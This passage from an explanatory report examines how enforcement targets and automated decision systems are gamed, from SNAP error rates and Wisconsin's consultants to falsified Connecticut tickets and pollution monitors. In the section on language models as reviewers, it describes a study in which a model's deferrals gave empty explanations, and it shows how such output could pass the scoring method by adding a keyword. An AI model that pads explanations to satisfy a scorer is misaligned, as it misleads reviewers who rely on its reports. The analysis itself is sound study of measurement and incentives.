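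By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid A$872,963.80 to 604 people, an average of about A$1,445 each. That is roughly four weeks of benefit, so it would leave little to cover other losses, such as late fees on rent. The Ombudsman found the compensation process neither fair nor reasonable, partly because people who wanted more had to find old records to support their claims, even though the agencies had made the error.

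DEWR had also commissioned Deloitte to review the whole framework. The corrected version of Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (September 2025) concludes that nobody could give assurance that the system followed the law. DEWR supplied documents listing more than 370 rules in the software, but did not consistently link them to the law or policy behind them. Rules about who should face a penalty were mixed with technical rules that kept the system running. Staff had to work backwards from the code and records to find out how the software had handled a case. Deloitte also received no records of human decisions in cases where the law required an official to use discretion.

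Deloitte discusses three further faults that harmed at least 1,326 people. Two went undetected for more than five years, and DEWR introduced the third while trying to fix one of the others. Deloitte considers "defect" an imprecise word for these faults because they came from poor translation of the programme's aims into software, not from technical breakdowns. A test of whether the code ran as its programmers intended could therefore have missed these faults.

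The unlawful cancellations may be only a small part of the problem. The Ombudsman knew of concerns about cancellations under another section of the law, and cites a Guardian report on an analysis which estimated that more than 300,000 people had their payments illegally cancelled. Temporary suspensions are also far more common than cancellations. ACOSS (2025), the organisation that had raised concerns with the Ombudsman, counts a million in a year. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, cites departmental data showing that providers issued 618,000 suspension notices between July and September 2025, up from 504,000 in the previous quarter. One person may receive several notices, and the totals do not show how many suspensions were mistaken.

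The figures that DEWR used to judge providers also did not necessarily reveal poor decisions. The Ombudsman found that a high share of providers' decisions were overturned, yet DEWR took relatively little action against them. DEWR also rated providers "moderate" on some criteria when it had too little data to assess them. The Ombudsman recommended publishing "not assessed" instead.

DEWR accepted the recommendations that applied to it in both of the Ombudsman's reports. In its mid-year budget update, the government announced A$44 million for repairs in 2026. The Point (2026) says the money will go largely towards human decision-makers who can consider each person's circumstances. They can do this only if they can record a failure without the software automatically cancelling the payment.

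### Work without a report in Arkansas

In June 2018 Arkansas became the first American state to take health coverage away from people who did not meet a work requirement. The rule applied to some adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and began with those aged 30 to 49. They had to spend 80 hours a month on work or activities such as training and volunteering, unless they qualified for an exemption. The state used its own data to exempt many people automatically, but the rest had to report their hours through a website. Anyone who failed to comply for three months lost coverage for the rest of the year.

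A person could therefore work full time and still lose coverage for not filing a report. In *Medicaid Work Requirements*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states by telephone, before and after the policy began, and compared changes in coverage and employment.

More than 95 per cent of the people targeted already met the requirement or should have been exempt, according to the survey. About a third had not heard of the requirement. The share of people aged 30 to 49 without insurance rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent between 2016 and 2018. Employment did not increase relative to the comparison groups. The survey relied on people's own accounts of their work and health, so the 95 per cent figure is an estimate, but it would have to be very wrong to change the conclusion.

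When most people already comply, even a fairly good reporting system will mostly penalise people who complied. Suppose 950 out of 1,000 people meet the requirement and nine in ten of them report successfully. The state will end coverage for the 95 who met the requirement but didn't report successfully and the 50 who didn't meet it, so about two-thirds of its decisions to end coverage will be mistaken.

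State officials defended the policy by pointing to several thousand enrollees who had found jobs, but that count could not show whether the policy worked because it included people who would have found jobs anyway. More than 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019. The state's monthly figures showed the losses within months, but only the survey showed how few of the people targeted had not been working.

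A federal law of July 2025 brings the idea back on a larger scale. From 1 January 2027, states that have extended Medicaid to more low-income adults must generally require those aged 19 to 64 to complete 80 hours of work or other approved activity a month, or show that they qualify for an exemption. States may start earlier, and the health department may give some of them until the end of 2028. Where possible, states must check available data, such as payroll records, before asking people for proof. For people with regular employers, that could prevent many of the errors seen in Arkansas, but payroll records are less likely to show the hours of a cleaner who works for cash or a man who cares for his sick father.

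### Language models as reviewers

Agencies can now also automate decisions that depend on written explanations. In 2026 the United States health department began using language models for work on state audits. An audit of a state's spending typically describes the problems auditors found and what the state plans to do about them, and a reviewer has to judge whether the plan is likely to work. Suppose two states both write that they have strengthened their checks on payments, but one has hired ten investigators and the other has only rewritten its manual. That statement alone doesn't show which state has fixed the problem, whether a language model or an official reviews it.

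The model's own explanations create a similar difficulty. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González (2026), of the bank Santander's AI laboratory, tested whether a model that appeared to follow a written policy was making sound decisions in *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B, an older language model, 300 invented banking cases. For each, the model had to choose one of five actions, such as approving the case or deferring it for further review, and explain its choice.

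When the model had only the written policy to guide it, 27 per cent of its deferrals gave a reviewer too little information to act on. In a typical one, the model followed the instruction to explain itself by citing "the complexity of the situation" when it asked for more information, but it did not name the missing document.

In another version, fixed rules outside the model decided the clearest cases. For example, they deferred any case whose file was less than 15 per cent complete. The share of empty deferrals fell to 7 per cent, and the share of correct decisions rose from 42 to 91 per cent. The comparison has several weaknesses:

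- The researchers automatically gave deferrals written by the fixed rules a perfect score. About 41 per cent of the deferrals that the model itself wrote in this version were still empty.
- The model deferred so few of the ordinary cases under the written policy that the fall from 27 to 7 per cent could be due to chance.
- The researchers also used fixed rules to determine the correct answers, which may have favoured the version with fixed rules.

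A model could satisfy the scoring method itself without writing anything useful. The method awards points for features such as length, numbers and certain phrases, and a deferral counts as empty if it scores below 0.3 for either specificity or explanation. One of the published examples scores 0.45 for explanation but only 0.25 for specificity, so it counts as empty. Adding the word "specifically", which is worth 0.10, would raise the specificity score to 0.35, and the deferral would pass without giving the reviewer any new information.

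Good explanations did not guarantee good decisions. When the researchers removed information from the files, only 9 per cent of deferrals in the version with fixed rules were empty, but just 39 per cent of its decisions were correct. Part of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because the researchers had set the correct answers using the complete files. Deferring may be sensible when documents are missing, even if the complete file would have justified approval.

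## Setting targets for the enforcing agency

Whatever software an agency uses, legislators may cut its budget if its error rate is too high, and managers may promote the officers who write the most tickets. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts that staff will then neglect work that these figures don't measure. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-aid programme once known as food stamps, is a well-documented example. The federal government used to pay states bonuses for low error rates, and many states manipulated their figures. Under a law passed in 2025, the same rate will determine whether a state pays nothing towards food benefits or hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

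### What the SNAP error rate counts

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, which came to $95.7 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, so they hand out money they haven't had to raise. To check their work, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) publishes a payment error rate for each state every year.

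State reviewers draw a random sample of households that receive benefits and investigate each case far more thoroughly than the original caseworker could. Federal staff then re-review some of these cases. The formula is:

error rate = (payments to ineligible households + overpayments to eligible households + underpayments to eligible households) ÷ all benefits paid

The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments instead of subtracting them. The anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) gives the example of a state that pays out $10 million in a month. It pays $200,000 to ineligible households, overpays others by $300,000 and underpays others by $100,000. Its error rate is 6 per cent, but would have been 4 per cent if the underpayments were subtracted. USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025) instructs reviewers to ignore errors of $58 or less unless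 the household was ineligible.

Politicians often cite the error rate as evidence of fraud, but USDA (2025) describes it as "not a measure of program fraud". Most errors are honest mistakes by caseworkers or recipients, and some involve no wrong payment. Since 2022, USDA has counted certain paperwork faults as errors. In an example from FRAC, a household's case counts as an error because the landlord left a phone number off a form that stated the rent correctly.

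The formula also leaves out people the state wrongly turns away, because reviewers sample only households that receive benefits. USDA measures wrongful denials separately, but states pay no penalty for them.

Suppose a state pays $6 million a month to households with simple cases, such as pensioners on a fixed income, and $4 million to households with complex ones, such as parents whose shifts change every week. Caseworkers make far more mistakes with the second group. The state then denies half the complex cases, regardless of whether they contain errors.

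| | Benefits paid | Share in error | Amount in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | $6 million | 2% | $120,000 |
| Complex cases | $4 million | 12% | $480,000 |
| **All cases before the denials** | **$10 million** | **6%** | **$600,000** |
| Simple cases | $6 million | 2% | $120,000 |
| Remaining complex cases | $2 million | 12% | $240,000 |
| **All cases after the denials** | **$8 million** | **4.5%** | **$360,000** |

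The error rate falls from 6 to 4.5 per cent although caseworkers are no more accurate with either group. At least $1.76 million (88 per cent) of the money the state stopped paying had gone to households entitled to it. If the formula counted that money as an error too, errors would total $2.12 million, or 21 per cent of the original $10 million.

### How Wisconsin lowered its rate

USDA used to pay bonuses to the states with the lowest and the most improved error rates, and it could fine states whose rates stayed high. The reviewers who looked for errors worked for the state agencies, which would gain if the reviewers found fewer.

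Wisconsin's error rate was 7.38 per cent in 2008. The state then hired a South Dakota consulting firm, and in 2009 the rate was 1.1 per cent, one of the lowest in the country. Agri-Pulse (2017) reports that the consultants received 15 per cent of the resulting $2.86 million bonus, or about $429,000.

In 2017 Wisconsin agreed to repay $6,991,905. According to the Justice Department's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state admitted that its reviewers had followed the consultants' advice in six ways:

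- They looked for grounds to drop cases that contained errors, by discouraging recipients from cooperating and by pursuing information they didn't need.
- They applied rules selectively so as to overturn or shrink errors.
- They asked recipients leading questions.
- They contested every difference between their findings and USDA's.
- They gave cases with errors extra scrutiny, with the aim of overturning the error or dropping the case.
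- They left verifying information out of the files they made available to USDA.

Dropping cases from the sample can by itself lower the error rate as much as Wisconsin's fell. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 households with equal benefits and 74 are ineligible, an error rate of 7.4 per cent. If reviewers find reasons to drop 64 of the 74, the rate becomes 10 out of 936, or 1.1 per cent. The state still pays all the ineligible households, and it has discarded evidence that could have shown why.

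Some of the staff knew this was gaming. They documented the consultants' instructions because they thought the methods lacked integrity and expected USDA to notice eventually.

Virginia had settled for more than $7 million shortly before Wisconsin did. By the time the consultant settled, the government had recovered more than $17 million from those two states and Alaska. The Justice Department's *Consultant Agrees to Pay $751,571 to Settle False Claims Act Liability* notes that the claims against her were only allegations, with no finding of liability.

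The problem went well beyond one firm's clients. USDA found biased practices in 42 of the 53 agencies that run SNAP. Eight states had reported error rates of 1.16 per cent or less for 2014, and USDA later found problems in all eight. The national rate was 3.66 per cent for 2014. USDA published no national rate for 2015 or 2016, and the rate for fiscal year 2017 was 6.3 per cent. Much of the increase probably came from more honest reviews, though some may reflect worse work by caseworkers. Congress abolished the bonuses in 2018.

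People still use the unreliable figures. Reason's *States Will Soon Face Huge Penalties for Their Food Stamp Mistakes* (2026) contrasts today's rate with "a mere 3.2 percent" in 2013, when the consultant was still advising states, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy has declined.

### Charging states by their error rate

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 tied much more money to the rate than the bonuses had. From October 2027, a state whose rate is 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of its residents' benefits. USDA (2026) put the national rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62 per cent, down from 10.93 per cent the year before. The table gives the number of states in each band, taken from *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* (Bauer and Schanzenbach, 2026). It also gives the annual bill for an invented state with $1 billion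 in benefits.

| Error rate | State's share of benefits | States in this band, 2025 rates | Bill on $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | None | 9 | None |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% | 6 | $50 million |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% | 16 | $100 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | 13, plus 6 with a delay | $150 million |

For the 2028 fiscal year, which starts in October 2027, states may choose whether their 2025 or 2026 error rate determines what they pay. After that, payments depend on the rate from three years earlier. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out that the 2025 fiscal year ended less than three months after Congress passed the law. States could therefore do little to change that year's rate.

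In the invented example, the state with a 6 per cent rate would owe 5 per cent of its $10 million in monthly benefits, or $500,000, but it would owe nothing after turning away half the complex cases.

The rate also depends heavily on chance, because it comes from a small sample. Federal reviewers examined only 155 cases in Delaware and 428 in Wisconsin in 2023. Bauer and Schanzenbach report that the average standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, so a typical 95 per cent confidence interval spans about 4.4 points. The middle bands of the table span only 2 points.

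With a standard error of that size, a state whose true rate is 5.5 per cent has about a one-in-three chance of a published rate of 6 per cent or more, which would bring a bill it doesn't deserve. A state that improves its true rate from 7 to 6 per cent has about a one-in-four chance that its published rate will rise, and its managers might then abandon reforms that were working. The older federal penalties, which remain in force, avoid some of this problem because they apply only if the lower end of a state's confidence interval is well above the national rate for two years running.

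### A reason to keep the rate high

The law gives states with the highest error rates more time before they must pay. A state with a rate of at least 13.33 per cent in 2025 will pay nothing in the 2028 fiscal year, and one with such a rate in 2026 will pay nothing until the 2030 fiscal year. A state just above that threshold would therefore lose money if it reduced its errors enough to fall below it.

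New Mexico's rate was 14.6 per cent in 2024. The official running the programme had made lowering it her priority and expected to get below 10 per cent by 2026. Kiowa County Press' *New Mexico agency seeks funds to bring down SNAP error rate* reports that the exception halted this progress. In December 2025 she told legislators that she faced a "balancing act" because she had to reduce the rate substantially, but not before October 2026, when the fiscal year that would decide the delay ended. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, estimated that falling below the line too soon could cost the state up to $153 million.

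In Maryland, a whistleblower alleged that two senior officials planned to leave errors uncorrected for the same reason. Southern Maryland Chronicle's *Maryland GOP Calls for Probe of SNAP Error Allegations* (2026) reports that the state's human services department did not deny that discussions had taken place, but denied that anyone had directed staff to maintain errors. Prosecutors had brought no charges. The New Mexico case is better evidence of the incentive, because the official described it openly and was acting in her state's financial interest.

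### How states have responded

Supporters of the law argue that states were careless because they were spending federal money, and there are signs that the threat of being billed has worked. Reason cites a survey in which states reported large investments in training, quality checks and new technology. New Jersey cut its error rate from 14 per cent to just under 7 per cent in a year, according to Latina Lista's *If Food Security Is National Security, Why Is Trump Handing the Bill* (2026). *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors* (Turman, 2026) reports that by December 2026 preliminary rates for the 2026 fiscal year were lower in 38 states and Washington, D.C.

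These figures can't show whether caseworkers are making better decisions or whether households with complicated lives are dropping out, because either would lower the rate. Some states have made it harder to apply. Since May 2026, New Mexico has required recipients to document what they spend on housing, utilities and dependants. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* counts roughly 100 bills in 35 states responding to the new law, including several that require citizens to prove their citizenship.

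The number of people on SNAP has fallen faster than expected. Truthout's *SNAP Participation Losses Far Exceed CBO’s Estimates*, a reprint of an analysis by the Center, projects that an average of 4.5 million fewer people received benefits in the 2026 fiscal year than in 2025. The Congressional Budget Office had predicted a drop of 2.8 million, assuming the new charge would have no effect until 2028. The Center considers the charge the most likely reason for the difference.

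That is plausible, but the same law introduced stricter work requirements and excluded many immigrants, and the forecast may have underestimated their effects. In Arizona, the caseload fell by about a quarter between July and November 2025, and the number of children on SNAP fell slightly faster than the number of adults. Work requirements aimed at adults without children would have produced a different pattern. Neither figure shows how many of the people who left were still eligible.

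States are also turning to software. *Georgia's SNAP payment errors could cost the state millions of dollars* (Homan, 2026) reports that Georgia has asked for federal waivers to automate more of its eligibility work. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for a vendor that would use machine learning to find and correct wrong decisions. According to WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026), the state's error rate for the year so far had crept up to 14.61 per cent. That figure covers decisions up to May 2026, and Florida signed the contract in September, so it doesn't measure the software's effect or support the article's suggestion that the effort backfired.

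In *Is This Working?*, Zielinskie, Esty and colleagues advise states to train statistical models on past errors and send the riskiest cases to a second reviewer. They recommend concentrating on errors above $58, because correcting a $20 mistake usually leaves the error rate unchanged. This makes sense for a state facing a large bill, but $20 a month matters to a family that is short of food. The paper also advises states to watch for rising denials and slower processing, and to test changes on randomly chosen cases.

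As with tax audits, the choice of what to predict will affect who faces extra checks. *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026), an analysis of federal review data from 2017 to 2023, found that households receiving close to the maximum benefit were more likely to have errors large enough to count. Self-employed people often had errors, but many were too small to count. SNAP pays the maximum to households with the least income to spend on food, so a model that predicts countable errors may single out some of the poorest recipients. The paper suggests testing such rules for bias before using them. Its data omitted households that turned out to be wholly ineligible, so a model built on the same data would not learn to recognise them.

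The state's response to a case flagged by the software matters just as much. A caseworker might compare two conflicting payslips and correct the benefit. Or the state might write to the family demanding documents and close the case if nobody replies, as Michigan's unemployment agency did when it treated silence as evidence of fraud. Both responses lower the SNAP error rate, but the letter is cheaper. States also get less federal help with staff costs, because their share of SNAP's running costs rose from 50 to 75 per cent in October 2026.

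In early December 2026 Congress was still arguing over whether to delay the charge for every state. The Republican chairman of the Senate agriculture committee had offered a delay of one year, and a leading Democrat wanted at least two.

### Offences brought to justice

Police forces face a similar temptation when they can choose which offences to pursue. In 2002 the British government set police and prosecutors in England and Wales a target of raising the number of offences brought to justice each year from about 1 million to 1.2 million by March 2006. It later raised the target to 1.25 million by March 2008. Convictions counted, as did cautions, penalty notices for disorder and formal warnings for possessing cannabis. A reprimand for a twelve-year-old who had stolen sweets therefore added as much to the total as a rape conviction after a long investigation.

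The total passed the target early and reached about 1.4 million. Most of the growth came from penalties that police could issue without going to court. Over the same period, the number of children who received their first reprimand, warning or conviction rose from under 90,000 in 2003–04 to about 110,000 in 2006–07. Rod Morgan, who chaired the Youth Justice Board until early 2007, complained that the target encouraged police to pursue children for trivial offences that schools and parents had once dealt with.

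The target applied throughout England and Wales, so there is no comparison group with which to prove that it caused the increase. But the Home Office's survey of young people found little change between 2003 and 2006 in how many admitted to offending, so a rise in youth crime is an unlikely explanation.

In 2008 the government narrowed the target to serious offences and added one to reduce the number of first-time young offenders. By 2010–11 that number was below 50,000. Police could achieve part of this fall by dealing informally with behaviour they would once have recorded, so the later figures are no better a guide to how children behaved than the earlier ones. The change may still have done good. Lesley McAra and Susan McVie's *Youth Justice?* (2007), which followed young people in Edinburgh, found that those drawn further into the justice system were less likely to stop offending than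 similar young people who were not. If the same was true in England, the original target may have caused some of the crime it was meant to reduce.

### Disputed tickets in Connecticut

An officer can also raise an activity count without stopping anyone. In 2018 the Connecticut State Police discovered that four troopers had recorded hundreds of traffic tickets that no driver had received, apparently to look more productive. After journalists reported the case in 2022, analysts at the University of Connecticut compared the police's records with those of the courts, which should have received a copy of every genuine ticket.

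A 2023 audit concluded that Connecticut troopers had very likely falsified at least 25,966 tickets between 2014 and 2021, and possibly as many as about 58,000. The suspect records listed a disproportionate number of white drivers. Connecticut uses these records to look for racial profiling, so false entries could have made the police appear fairer than they were.

The troopers' union rejected the findings, and the state hired Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Her 2024 report attributed most of the mismatches to carelessness and poor data entry, such as warnings that troopers had recorded as tickets. It found strong grounds to suspect only seven officers of deliberate falsification.

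The audit could show that a figure was wrong by comparing two sets of records, but finding out why took an investigation, with interviews and a close look at individual cases. Whatever the cause, a manager who hands out assignments by ticket count could not rely on the figures. They were also easy to inflate, because an invented ticket has no driver to complain about it.

### Paying reviewers from what they refuse

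Governments sometimes build the reward into a contract. Since January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has been testing a scheme called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) in six states. Technology companies use artificial intelligence to help review requests for treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as certain skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee operations for arthritis. Medicare pays each company a share of the spending that the company prevents.

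Reducing unnecessary surgery is a reasonable aim, because such surgery harms patients and wastes money. But refusing a needed operation averts as much spending as refusing a useless one. Suppose a company receives 15 per cent of the spending it averts and reviews 100 requests for a $10,000 procedure, 20 of which are wasteful. It earns $30,000 if it refuses only those 20, and $45,000 if it also refuses ten patients who need the procedure.

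Medicare has included several safeguards against wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse a request, doctors can resubmit or appeal, and Medicare adjusts the companies' payments based on measures of quality. In the example, the company would still gain from a wrongful refusal unless it expected to lose more than $1,500 through successful appeals and lower quality payments. A wrongful refusal would still count towards the company's savings if the patient gave up without appealing, so the savings alone cannot show whether the scheme is reducing waste.

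### The case for targets

Scandals are a biased sample of how targets perform, because a target that works doesn't lead to repaid bonuses or a prosecutor's report. The best evidence in favour of targets comes from English hospitals, where researchers had better data and looked for the harm that critics had predicted.

From about 2000, the government set English hospitals strict limits on waiting times, published ratings of their performance and sometimes removed managers who failed. Scotland had a similar health service but did not impose the same regime. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Carol Propper and colleagues (2010) compared the two countries and concluded that the targets had shortened waits in England. They found no sign that hospitals had shifted effort away from less closely monitored care, or that patients were in worse health when they left.

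In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009), Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied the four-hour limit for emergency departments, a crude target that many doctors resented. The share of patients seen within the limit rose from around 80 per cent to more than 95 per cent within a few years. They tested for several kinds of neglect and gaming and found no evidence of any. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the limit raised hospitals' costs but reduced deaths within 30 days by about 14 per cent among the patients it affected.

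Bevan and Hood took a gloomier view of the same period in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). They described the queues of ambulances outside emergency departments, and also ambulance services whose recorded response times clustered suspiciously just below the eight-minute limit. An eye hospital in Bristol met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. A consultant there estimated that at least 25 patients had lost some of their sight as a result.

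These accounts can be reconciled, because the targets could have helped most patients while badly harming a few. Bevan and Hood accepted that reported waits had improved dramatically, but thought nobody had audited the figures well enough to know how much of the improvement was genuine. The statistical studies suggest that much of it was. However, they estimate average effects across many hospitals, and harm to 25 patients at one eye clinic would not show up in national figures for deaths or health on discharge.

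Those hospitals differ from enforcement agencies in ways that matter when applying the results. A long wait is itself part of the harm the target was meant to prevent, so a hospital that really shortened waits helped its patients. A ticket, a caution or an averted payment is only an indirect sign that enforcement has served the law's purpose. An emergency department also can't easily improve its figures by turning away its most complicated patients, whereas a welfare agency can turn away complicated claimants by asking for another document.

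Patients generally want what the target rewards, and they notice when they don't get it. People subject to enforcement may want the opposite of what its targets reward, and those it wrongly excludes often disappear from the data. Propper and colleagues suggested that targets may work best where there is broad agreement that performance must improve in a particular way. Almost everyone wanted shorter hospital queues, but legislators disagree about whether SNAP should mainly avoid wrong payments or reach every hungry family. Using the error rate as the target puts the first aim ahead of the second.

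Money may matter too. English hospitals met their targets while the government was rapidly increasing health spending. Scottish spending also rose, so extra money alone doesn't explain England's shorter waits, but it may have let managers meet the targets without cutting other services. States, by contrast, are trying to reduce their SNAP errors while the federal government pays a smaller share of their staff costs.

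Some enforcement work resembles the hospital cases. The invented housing inspectorate could set a limit on how long a tenant waits for someone to make a leaking boiler safe. The tenant would know if the inspector hadn't come, and every day saved would reduce the danger. The inspectorate would still need to check whether staff were neglecting tenants with slower hazards, such as damp, as the eye hospital neglected its follow-up patients.

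## Anticipating gaming by regulated people and firms

Regulated people and firms also respond to an agency's figures. A landlord who learns that flats with a current boiler certificate rarely get a visit has a reason to obtain a certificate, whether or not anybody looks at the boiler. He may learn this from published guidance, a consultant or other landlords. If the agency chose its signals from old records, those records come from a time when fewer people had a reason to fake the signals.

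### A game with a published rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people according to their features x. Contestant sees the rule and may change x to Δ(x) at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he changes his features only if he can turn a rejection into an acceptance at a cost of less than 2.

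Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features. She chooses f to maximise the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x), where h(x) is the correct answer. Because she moves first, she should choose the rule that works best after people have responded to it, even if another rule fits the old data better. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that selects pupils by the number of books in their homes, because that number predicts success. Parents could respond by filling an attic with books nobody reads.

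The invented housing inspectorate can use the same reasoning. Suppose 100 landlords are spread evenly over a safety scale from 0 to 100, and the inspectorate wants to visit those below 60. It gives each landlord a score and visits everyone who scores below a pass mark. A landlord's score equals his true safety unless he inflates it. A visit costs him £500 in time and lost rent, and he can add a point by spending £25 on photographs and certificates that change nothing in the flat, so he will buy up to 20 points to avoid a visit.

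With a pass mark of 60, the landlords between 40 and 60 all spend enough on paperwork to reach it, and 20 dangerous landlords escape inspection. If the inspectorate anticipates this and raises the pass mark to 80, landlords above 60 can still afford to reach it, while those below 60 would have to spend more than the visit costs. The inspectorate then visits all the dangerous landlords and no others. But the 20 safe landlords between 60 and 80 spend an average of £250 each on paperwork that makes them no safer.

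This solution depends on everyone facing the same costs. Suppose half the landlords at every level of safety are companies whose staff can produce the paperwork for £12.50 a point, so they can afford 40 points.

| Cost of a point | Pass mark | Dangerous landlords who avoid a visit | Safe landlords who get one |
|---|---|---|---|
| £25 for everyone | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| £25 for everyone | 80 | 0 | 0 |
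| £12.50 for companies, £25 for others | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| £12.50 for companies, £25 for others | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| £12.50 for companies, £25 for others | 100 | 0 | 10 |

With mixed costs, the inspectorate makes at least ten mistakes wherever it sets the pass mark. It can only choose between missing dangerous companies and visiting safe landlords who have no staff to do their paperwork.

Hardt and colleagues' model treats every change as gaming, because Jury judges people by their original features. But some changes make a flat safer. Suppose a landlord can also add a point by spending £40 on better alarms and wiring, which raises the flat's true safety by a point too. If this were the only way to raise a score, the inspectorate could leave the pass mark at 60. Landlords with scores between 47.5 and 60 would make the repairs, and every flat that passed would be safe.

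A landlord who can gain points through either repairs or paperwork will choose paperwork if it costs him only £25 a point. The inspectorate could halve the credit it gives for paperwork, which would raise his cost to £50 a point. Or it could check one in ten false claims and fine him £200 for each false point, which would add an average of £20 a point and bring his cost to £45. Either measure would make repairs cheaper than paperwork. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk in its subtitle as the lever this field of research has lacked.

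Kleinberg and Raghavan, in *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, model people who can put effort into either improvement or gaming. They prove that if any reasonable scoring rule can lead people to choose a particular kind of improvement, a simple linear rule can too. In a linear rule, the agency gives each feature a fixed number of points and adds them up. An inspectorate that wants landlords to make repairs may therefore gain more from choosing the right points than from using a more complicated formula.

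Calculating the best rule can be very hard. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method for cases where the cost of a change depends in a simple way on where a person starts and finishes, as it does when parents buy books. For costs in general, they proved that no efficient method can get reliably close to the best rule unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can always find even a rule that is merely better than its near neighbours. These are worst-case results, so they matter little to an inspectorate with a single pass mark and more to an agency whose software uses thousands of features.

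### Reporting something false

The easiest way to improve a signal is often to lie. In the 1990s, Colombia began giving households a poverty score from 0 to 100, based on interviews about their housing, possessions and schooling. Families below a cut-off, 47 in towns, could qualify for subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) examined the distribution of these scores over about a decade. At first the distribution was smooth around the cut-off. Around the time the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp drop appeared at the cut-off, with many more households just below it than just above.

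Real poverty should not change abruptly at 47, and statisticians can test for such a jump. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, report that the manipulation amounted to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. They also quote anecdotes from Camacho and Conover about people hiding their assets and even "borrowing and lending children".

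The families may not have been mainly responsible. The drop at the cut-off was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians had scores altered to win votes. An agency that checked only whether families told the truth could miss an official who changed the form afterwards.

People may also change their answers without knowing the formula. Björkegren and colleagues cite an experiment in Indonesia that added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. The question led people to underreport owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer.

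Automatic sensors are supposed to prevent this kind of lying. Monitors in the chimneys of large Chinese power plants send readings to the government. In July 2014, existing coal plants had to meet stricter sulphur dioxide limits of 50 milligrams per cubic metre in certain key regions and 200 in most other places. In *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China*, Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) compared the chimney readings with satellite measurements of the air around the plants, before and after the change. Where the new limit was looser, both sources broadly showed a fall in pollution. In the key regions, the monitors recorded a fall that the satellite measurements did not confirm.

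The mismatch appeared where plants had the most to gain from false readings, so misreporting is a plausible explanation. But satellites also detect sulphur dioxide from other sources near a plant, and they can't show what came out of a particular chimney.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, by Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied another, more encouraging Chinese case, in which cities automated their monitoring of outdoor air. Reported levels of coarse particles rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed high, which suggests that city officials had been understating them. Automation made that harder. The result may not carry over to power plants, because each plant has the monitor in its own chimney.

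### Behaving well on the right days

A firm or city can also send accurate readings that give a false picture. Many American air-quality monitors measure fine particles only one day in six. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the dates every year, according to an Economist article excerpted in Law in Action's *When the Cat's Away the Mice Pollute*. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days.

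Slashdot's *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon*, another excerpt of the article, reports that Zou compiled daily satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 for the areas around some 1,200 monitoring sites. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the sites reported only once every six days, and the air around those sites was 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days. Weather and factory routines don't follow a six-day cycle, so they can't easily explain the gap. Zou also found that after the authorities retired a monitor, pollution on its former reporting days promptly rose to the level of other days.

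If the air is 1.6 per cent cleaner on one day in six, an average based only on those days will be about 1.3 per cent too low. A city with a true average of 12.1 micrograms per cubic metre would report 11.9 and appear to meet a limit of 12. The national figure of 1.6 per cent includes many places with no reason to cheat. Zou found that the effect came mainly from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially in periods of high pollution, when a city was at greater risk of breaking the limit. The American Economic Association notes that the counties with the largest gaps tended to have wood-product factories or mines.

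Cities issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which led Zou to suspect that local governments helped coordinate the factories' cuts. Keeping the dates secret from factories would therefore not be enough, because state and local agencies run the monitors and have to know when to switch them on. A continuous monitor avoids the problem as long as it keeps running.

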